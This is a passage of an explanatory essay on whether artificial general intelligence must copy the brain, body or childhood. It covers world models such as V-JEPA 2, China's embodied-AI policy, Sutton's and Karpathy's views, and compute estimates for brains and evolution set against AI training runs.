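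| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each figure for the tasks with objects averages 20 trials, ten in each of two laboratories. With so few trials, a measured success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 43% and 82%. This uncertainty may partly explain why V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up a box and placing it elsewhere than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The longer task also came with two extra photographs of the intermediate steps.

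Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a world model from Nvidia that generates video. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's case for predicting features, but they adapted Cosmos for robot control themselves and believe nobody had reported doing so before.

V-JEPA 2 has clear limits. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. The model takes its goals as photographs, not words, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. It is good evidence that a machine can learn useful physics mostly by watching, which supports LeCun's view more than the view that every machine has to learn by acting. Its training was also far from a human childhood, since a million hours of video would take 114 years to watch without a break.

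### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. In Paris in July 2026, he argued that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from text (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

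By late 2026 the company had publicly shown little to support this. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models and one of the V-JEPA 2 researchers, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products.

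Most of the recent evidence comes from academic papers by LeCun and people who work with him. *LeWAM*, which Balestriero (2026) published in October, trains a JEPA's features, predictions and choice of actions together, whereas earlier systems learned them in separate stages. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, up from 10.9%. Planning was also 32 times faster. Long tasks were a weakness of V-JEPA 2, so this is progress, though the system still fails more than half of them.

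In another project, a New York University team that includes LeCun has developed a world model that adjusts to surprises after training, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). The model adjusts while it plans, for example when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

LeCun and Balestriero also posted a study on 29 October in which they claim that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) writes in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. That would be a strong argument for using such models in robots, but it would not show that they can do the mathematics, programming and writing that LLMs do. AGI needs both sets of abilities.

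### China's plans

China's government backs brain-inspired and embodied AI more than any other country's does. In June 2023 Huang Tiejun, then director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), described three paths to AGI and did not ask China to choose between them. The first is to train large models on huge amounts of data, as OpenAI does. The second is to train an embodied model by reinforcement learning in a real or virtual world. The third is to make a digital copy of the brain, which Huang described as copying evolution's homework.

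Official documents followed a similar course:

- In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote AGI. They support LLMs and also tell researchers to explore embodied and brain-like intelligence as new paths.
- In November 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027.
- In March 2025 the premier's annual report to the legislature mentioned embodied AI for the first time, as an industry of the future alongside quantum technology and 6G.
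- In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan named embodied AI and brain–computer interfaces as new sources of growth. The legislature approved the plan itself, which runs from 2026 to 2030, in March 2026.

Of these documents, only Beijing's is mainly about AGI. The national ones are mostly industrial policy, and a government might want humanoid robots for its factories or its ageing population whatever it believes about the nature of intelligence. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned of excess in the industry, saying that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots and that many of the robots were very similar.

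Most English-language accounts of the programme as a route to AGI rely on the work of one group, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and their colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their translations are very useful for learning what Chinese scientists have said, but less so for judging how much money or influence each scientist has. A security research centre also has reason to pay most attention to the boldest statements.

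*Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by the same group, describes a pilot programme in Wuhan. The plan is to spread AI through the city's factories, businesses and public services so that it can learn from real events and become more general. The programme is also meant to help the state supervise social life. Calling this embodied AI stretches the term, since the "body" is the sensors and machines of a whole city. The report documents plans and installations, but these don't show that connecting a system to a city made it more intelligent.

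### What Chinese laboratories have built

Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In 2023 he urged the Chinese government to give AGI the same priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. Zhu compares LLMs to parrots, which repeat what they have heard, and wants machines that are more like crows. His favourite example is a crow that drops nuts on a road for cars to crack. It has learned to do this at a pedestrian crossing, where it can collect the nuts safely when the traffic stops. Zhu uses the phrase "small data, big task" for this kind of learning, because the crow was not given millions of examples.

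BIGAI's best-known result is Tong Tong, a virtual girl who lives in a simulated home. The institute presented her in January 2024 and said that she had the abilities of a three- or four-year-old. Her built-in values lead her to find her own tasks. If she values tidiness, she will straighten a crooked picture or fetch a towel to wipe up spilled milk. The idea behind her is close to Turing's child machine. But a demonstration in a simulated home covers only a small part of what a three-year-old can do, and the comparison with a child is the institute's own.

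BAAI published a more detailed result on Huang's brain-copying path in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. Its BAAIWorm joins a model of the *C. elegans* nervous system to a simulated body in a simulated fluid. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. Its builders could also change the connections and see how the movement changed, which makes the model more informative than lifelike movement alone. However, they had to fit many of its settings, so it is still some way from a validated emulation.

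Neither result is close to AGI, and both come from much smaller efforts than China's work on LLMs. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all compete mainly by building large models. BAAI itself built Wu Dao 2.0, one of the largest models of 2021, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works, has developed a series of large models called Zidong Taichu. Even BIGAI combines the approaches. Its researchers helped to build LEO, an agent based on an existing LLM. LEO answers questions about three-dimensional rooms, finds its way around them and moves objects with a robot arm in simulation.

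## The case that copying is unnecessary

DeepSeek, Alibaba and their American rivals are betting that a machine can reach general intelligence without copying the human brain, body or childhood. The case for this view starts from Marr's point that the same task can be done by different methods. Evolution had to build minds from living cells, and it could only modify animals that already worked. Engineers can use materials that no animal has, start again from scratch, and copy a finished system exactly. The best design for a machine may therefore be one that evolution could not have reached. Engineers can also test a machine for the abilities they want and keep whatever improves its scores, whether or not a brain does anything similar.

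### The comparison with flight

People who think copying is unnecessary often point to aircraft. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that artificial flight succeeded when inventors stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that fly exactly like pigeons.

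Birds and aircraft stay up by the same physics. The lift on a wing is

*L* = ½ × ρ × *v*² × *S* × *C*

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the area of the wing, and *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. An engineer who wants more lift can enlarge the wing or fly faster, and has no need of feathers. A bird's wing also has to push the bird forward, which is why it flaps. The English inventor George Cayley realised by 1799 that a machine could divide the work between a fixed wing and a separate source of thrust.

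But early designers did study birds. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, called his 1889 book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards twist their wingtips to recover their balance, and he and his brother Orville built gliders with wings that twisted too. When a glider produced less lift than the published figures predicted, the brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. They flew a powered aircraft two years later, in 1903. They borrowed one idea from birds and worked out the rest by measurement, so their success is a better argument against copying every detail of the brain than against brain-inspired AI.

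The Wrights could also measure lift directly and use a formula to work out what to change. Nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence. Researchers can predict fairly well how an LLM's average error will fall as they enlarge it, but not which new abilities it will gain. Without a theory, it is harder to know which parts of the brain, like a bird's feathers, don't need to be copied. Supporters can reply that training makes up for the missing theory, because it lowers the error whether or not anyone understands how.

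### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical case for relying on general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation have outperformed methods with built-in human knowledge by a large margin.

His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Built-in knowledge helps a researcher whose project lasts three years, because computers hardly improve in that time. In the long run, that knowledge limits the program's performance, because it tends to complicate the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

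Many researchers tried to program a human understanding of chess. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 instead searched enormous numbers of possible moves. Those researchers complained that this was brute force and not how people play. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Programmers had worked hard to reduce the need for search by using human knowledge, but the winning programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

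In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used statistical methods and far more computation. Neural networks later did better still, with even less built-in knowledge and much more data.

Sutton chose these examples himself, and they suit his argument. A chess or Go program knows the exact rules, so it can practise almost without limit, which is impossible for most of what people do. The record also favours building in a few assumptions rather than none, since Sutton acknowledges that vision networks kept some, such as convolution, which means looking for the same small patterns everywhere in an image.

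The lesson also counts against some kinds of copying much more than others. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", and his list of things to leave out includes space, objects and symmetries. The Thousand Brains Project's Monty has this kind of knowledge built in, so Sutton would expect general methods to overtake it as computation gets cheaper. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", and he does not object to copying the brain's method of learning, provided that the method improves with more computation.

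### Sutton's objection to LLMs

Sutton thinks LLMs are the wrong route, although companies often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* to justify making them ever larger. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he says that an LLM learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He also says it has no goal, because predicting text does nothing to change the text. These criticisms fit pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that follows it. When Patel raises this, Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by calculation but has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

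By 2026 he was describing LLMs as both a good and a bad example of his lesson. They became powerful by using huge amounts of computation, but they depend on human writing, which is finite. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed don't think that artificial training data will supply the rest. Javed gives the example of a drone that has to navigate by echoes, as a bat does. Someone would first have to work out what training data it needs, so progress would still depend on human experts. Their interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by comparing them with real roads, and that an agent should learn to do this for itself.

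David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Sutton propose a different approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their agent would have one long stream of experience, perhaps lasting years, rather than a chatbot's many short conversations. It would act through software and instruments as well as by talking. Its rewards would come from measured results rather than from a person judging its ideas in advance, because that person can't reward a good idea they fail to appreciate. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how much each of these counted. The agent would plan with a world model that it kept correcting.

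They see AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems, as an early example. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language. It then generated 100 million more by trying steps and using a proof checker to find which ones worked. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and Javed call their company Oak Lab, which matches the name of Sutton's proposed design, OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would pick out features of its experience, set itself the goal of bringing each one about, and learn a skill for doing so. It would also learn what each skill leads to, so that it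 could plan in large steps. Sutton said in Shanghai that nobody can build the whole design yet and that AGI might take 5, 10 or 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*).

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, rejects copying what people know but takes the way animals learn as his model. He told Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only "a small veneer on the surface".

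Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how knowledge builds up over generations. No one can work out from scratch how to find, kill and safely eat a seal in the Arctic, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but still considers this kind of copying a small addition to trial and error. LLMs are as hard to reconcile with his view as with Moravec's, because they acquired much of human language and reasoning without first acquiring the abilities that humans share with other animals.

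Patel returned to the argument in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. Imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. A network that types at random will almost never produce a correct proof, so it will almost never earn a reward. One that has learned from human proofs will sometimes succeed, and training can build on those successes. Patel expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors much like the ones Sutton describes.

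### Agüera y Arcas's change of mind

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who trained in physics and computational neuroscience, once thought that making machines think would take a fundamentally new insight, probably from neuroscience, because the brain was "the only known embodiment of general intelligence". In *What is the future of intelligence?*, an essay for *Nature* that Briefly excerpts, he recalls that ten years earlier he would have scoffed at the suggestion that people already knew how to do it.

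In the introduction to his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, which is available online, Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes the period when his team was building the program that suggests the next word on Android phones. Researchers already knew that predicting text perfectly would require general intelligence. To finish a sentence giving the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies, a program needs the mountain's height, the thickness of a penny and some arithmetic. To predict what a woman's friends did when she stayed indoors for days after her dog died, it needs some idea of what they thought she was feeling. Most researchers took this as proof that text prediction would always be mediocre.

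He changed his mind in 2021 because of LaMDA, a very large next-word predictor with a standard design and no special component for reasoning or common sense. It still passed a range of aptitude tests and could hold an interesting, if imperfect, conversation. He now believes that prediction and intelligence are the same thing.

A simple calculation helps to explain why the keyboard programs had given so little warning. Most words are easy to predict, like the one after "Humpty". Suppose that only one word in a hundred takes real understanding, and that a larger model raises the probability it gives to the right word in those cases from 0.2 to 0.9. Its average error falls by

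0.01 × (−log 0.2 + log 0.9) ≈ 0.015

which a phone user would hardly notice. The same improvement could turn a program that fails most tests of understanding into one that passes them.

Even if perfect prediction requires intelligence, however, a real model trained on a limited amount of text might stop far short of it. LaMDA went much further than Agüera y Arcas had expected, but that doesn't show that such models can become fully intelligent. Later systems also learned by reinforcement and used tools such as calculators and web browsers, so their successes don't show that prediction is enough by itself. Agüera y Arcas limits his claim to tasks that a person can do at a keyboard, which excludes physical tasks such as walking the dog and folding the laundry.

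### The record by December 2026

LLM-based systems have since done far more than LaMDA could, and their record is the main evidence that copying the brain is unnecessary. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. By October 2026, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts worked through the proof and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

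On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis implies that the best simple estimate of how many prime numbers lie below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

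No training text contained this proof, so Claude did more than repeat what people had written. It also didn't write as a mathematician would. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

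Paid work is a broader test than mathematics, because most jobs have no automatic checker. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is very fast progress in 13 months, though Fable 5.2 still falls short on more than half of the projects.

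### Are LLMs a second example?

The argument for copying people depends on the premise that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. If LLM-based systems also have it, the premise is false, and engineers who want to look for designs similar to one that already works can start from an LLM.

An interview with MIT's Poggio Lab presents Agüera y Arcas as holding that LLMs are truly intelligent and don't just imitate intelligence. He argues that intelligence is something a system does, whatever it is made of. He imagines an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes. If it did everything a kidney does, the patient who needed it wouldn't care that it contained no living cells. The range of LLMs' abilities also supports his view. Even Silver and Sutton grant that a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose illnesses and summarise legal documents.

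AGI means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and by this standard LLM-based systems were not yet a second example of general intelligence, after humans, in December 2026. A system that fails most freelance projects doesn't have that range, and neither does one that cannot keep learning by updating its weights after release. Sutton reaches the same conclusion by a weaker argument. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks LLMs have no goals. That view is hard to maintain about an agent that spends hours completing a freelance project.

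The success of a design that is only loosely like a brain has still weakened the argument for copying the brain. Unlike the existence of intelligent animals, it makes it more likely that many designs work. Engineers no longer have to treat the brain as the only working model for proving theorems or writing programs, but people and other animals are still the best examples available for learning a job over months or doing skilled work with the hands.

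### Ghosts and animals

Those who favour copying also reply that LLMs do copy people. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a blog post of 1 October 2025 that responded to Sutton's interview. The post, as reposted by MarketNews, describes LLMs as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". Karpathy calls them ghosts because they come from imitating what people have put on the internet, whereas animals come from evolution. In a later interview quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, he says he is very hesitant to take inspiration from brains because engineers aren't running the process that produced them.

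On this account, an LLM copies the products of human intelligence without copying the brain and body that produced them. A proof or a recipe records the result of someone's thinking, and often some of the steps. A network that learns to predict enough of these records can pick up methods of thinking without having anything like a human brain.

The biggest difference between LLMs and aircraft is that an LLM learns from trillions of words written by people, who already had general intelligence, while the Wrights' aircraft learned nothing from birds' recorded behavior. An LLM is therefore not an independent second example of general intelligence, as an alien mind would be. It does show that a machine can do without the brain's machinery once people have written down enough of what they know. That is enough for an engineer, because the writing already exists. People also rely on this written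 knowledge.

It is harder to tell whether a system trained on human writing can go beyond it. Silver and Sutton think imitation alone is not enough, because a machine trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have learned Newton's physics and would need experiments to find anything better. The Riemann proof shows that a system that starts from human text can make a major discovery, at least where a computer can check its work. In most of science, checking a result takes an experiment, which is slower and more expensive.

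Karpathy thinks engineers might gradually make the ghosts more like animals, and that they should try. He also thinks the two might stay permanently different, as planes and birds have, and that the ghosts could still change the world. A machine that reached general intelligence without learning from human writing would be a truly independent example of it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go without studying human games, but people gave it the rules, and nobody has built a generally intelligent machine this way.

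## How much of evolution and childhood can be skipped

Evolution took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and each person takes about twenty years to grow up. Turing expected engineers to be faster, and later researchers have tried to work out how much faster by asking how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence and how much computation that took.

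### The evolutionary argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the case for optimism in two premises, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

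Conclusion: people can probably build human-level AI before long.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. One reason to accept it is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to solve it too. Another is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. Both reasons hold only if evolution was not extraordinarily lucky.

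Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, anyone who wondered how often it evolves would live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. All evolved observers will find that evolution produced them, so this fact favours neither easy nor hard evolution. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that our existence favours theories on which more observers exist. If easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many people in our position as hard evolution, our existence multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and biological evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to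 one would barely matter.

The Self-Indication Assumption lets us conclude a great deal from our existence alone. It also implies that anyone who thinks the universe might contain infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does. Some philosophers accept this, but few others will accept a case for AI that depends on it.

### Evidence that escapes the selection effect

Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. Yet crows and octopuses are clever, and elephants use tools and have some sense of number. These animals therefore make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to complex learning.

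Even if clever animals evolved several times, human-level intelligence may still have depended on luck. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Clever brains may likewise have depended on some obscure feature of early neurons. It might also be impossible to extend a crow's way of thinking to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't grow into a general one.

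Timing is another clue. Robin Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and considers only the cases where that person succeeds. In those cases, each very hard lock takes about the same time to pick, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. About the same amount of time is left over at the end of the hour.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. Suppose evolution had to complete *n* hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable life. Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish as early as Earth did is about

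(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

This probability is about 20% for 7 hard steps, 1% for 20, and three in ten billion for 100. Evolution therefore probably involved only a few hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this kind of reasoning, used it to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason why evolution should take about as long to produce intelligence as a planet stays habitable. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes much more, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

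The most important question for engineers is which evolutionary steps were hard. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the first complex cells, engineers can skip them by using computers. Shulman and Bostrom think the evidence gives the evolutionary argument moderate support if we reject the Self-Indication Assumption. That assessment seems fair. The record of AI research is better evidence in one respect, because we would still be here even if every attempt to build an intelligent machine had failed.

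### How much computation a brain does

Anyone who wants to rerun evolution, or only a childhood, needs to know how much computation a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts on this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He puts most weight on counting the signals that cross synapses:

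10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, though he is less sure of that.

His other methods give wider ranges. Scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, while comparing image-recognition programs with the visual cortex gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹.

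These are estimates of what would be *enough*, given the right software. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer might work out how many bricks could do the same job as the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

### Adding up a childhood and all of evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used such estimates to forecast when AI would transform the world. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with six biological quantities, or "anchors". One is the computation a human brain does while it matures, and another is the computation evolution has done since the first neurons.

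With Carlsmith's central figure, an upbringing takes about

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is nearly 32 years, which is longer than a childhood, but using 20 years instead would make little difference at this level of precision.

Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For an earlier estimate, in 2012, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time, mostly in insects, and considered neuron models from very crude to very detailed. They estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, although the inputs they list give a lower end nearer 10³⁴. Over the whole year, their published range comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

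Carlsmith's central figure is about 10⁴ FLOP per second for each neuron. Combined with Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons, it gives 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution, so Cotra's 10⁴¹ could easily be too low. None of these totals includes the animals' bodies and surroundings, which already existed in nature but which a simulation would have to supply in some form.

Training runs are much easier to measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

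| Process | Main estimate, in FLOP | Range, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A human upbringing | 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁶ on Carlsmith's plausible range, and 10³⁰ if a brain needs 10²¹ per second |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | – |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ (Cotra) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ (Shulman and Bostrom) |

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has used 100 times as much computation as an upbringing, on the central estimate. On Carlsmith's plausible range, the ratio could be from 1 to 10,000. If a brain needs 10²¹ FLOP per second, the model has used 10,000 times less than a child. The model has used a million billion times less than evolution on Cotra's figure, and at least a trillion times less at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

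So engineers have given machines many human abilities without performing anything like evolution's computation. The comparison with childhood is harder to interpret. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation is right, training LLMs has taken more computation than a child's brain performs while growing up, and LLMs still lack some of a person's abilities, so something other than computation is missing. But the brain may do more computation than Carlsmith thinks.

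A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while an LLM starts with random weights but can read what millions of adults wrote. A count of one training run leaves out the failed experiments that came before it and the thinking of the people who designed it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such figures are almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He makes the case through imaginary conversations with forecasters.

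Yudkowsky thinks the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. He compares it to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison seriously only because they don't know how a brain or a future AGI would use computation. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do very many things at once. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another, so it can do some tasks with far less computation.

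Yudkowsky argued that the computation needed for AGI falls as people learn more about how to build it. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no better idea than to rerun evolution. By 2021, researchers had methods that needed far less computation. He therefore considered the estimate based on evolution a predictable overestimate, and expected researchers to find methods that needed even less computation and that no forecaster could describe in advance.

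Cotra had anticipated part of this. She treats her report's estimates as a rough ceiling because, once a laboratory can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably take that route or find a cheaper one. She also allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that an expensive route sets a ceiling only if it works. He suspected that enlarging the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop bringing improvements soon after GPT-3's level.

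The comparison with watts also leaves out that AI systems had been improving fairly steadily as engineers gave them more computation, which was a reason to extrapolate from computation that didn't apply to electricity. Carl Shulman argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that forecasters should pay most attention to computation, because the computation available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, objected that a steady number of researchers can still produce better and better algorithms.

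Computer chess gives some support to both sides. A commenter compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. Computation therefore mattered more than ideas for reaching the 1995 standard. Reaching the 2015 standard also required better ideas, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old program up to it.

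### How the forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky's first example of a failed forecast comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain does about 10¹³ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but without producing human-level AI. Readers of the essay pointed out that Moravec had also written of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. That forecast could still be roughly right.

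Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the dispute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, concludes that the middle date now looks about twenty years too late. (It also gives the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, not 10⁴¹.)

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figures show them becoming three times as efficient each year. She had relied mainly on a study of how much computation programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which found that they needed 44 times less by 2019. Progress was faster on newer, harder tasks because there was more left to improve. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this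 part of the forecast than on any other.

Effective computation combines the amount available with how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. To increase it a trillion times takes

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

The forecaster Tom Davidson published a later version of the model in 2023. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into it, the expected date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. As of December 2026, it was too early to test that prediction.

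The retrospective also finds that the choice of biological anchor mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and keeping only the estimates based on a human brain barely changes the date. This supports Cotra's general method, but it also means the evolution figure contributed very little. How quickly engineers learned to use computation well mattered most, and Yudkowsky had said nobody could forecast that reliably. Kaplan also credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

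But Yudkowsky's doubts about the GPT design look mistaken. LLMs have gone far beyond GPT-3, and the new kind of AI that he expected to replace them had not appeared by early 2026. Engineers made the models bigger, but they also added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. He was right that 2052 was probably too late, though mostly because existing methods improved quickly.

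### Shortcuts that evolution lacked

Cotra's figure for evolution is 15 orders of magnitude above the largest of Kaplan's training runs. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that engineers might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding evolution's waste, but said they had no good way to tell which. Several kinds of saving are easy to identify.

Engineers can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring, which includes resisting parasites and growing up quickly. A cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring if its brain uses too much food or it dies before its learning is useful. Evolution also had to produce the chemistry that powers a cell, which engineers can skip by plugging in a computer. They can also test a program on a short problem instead of running it for a whole lifetime.

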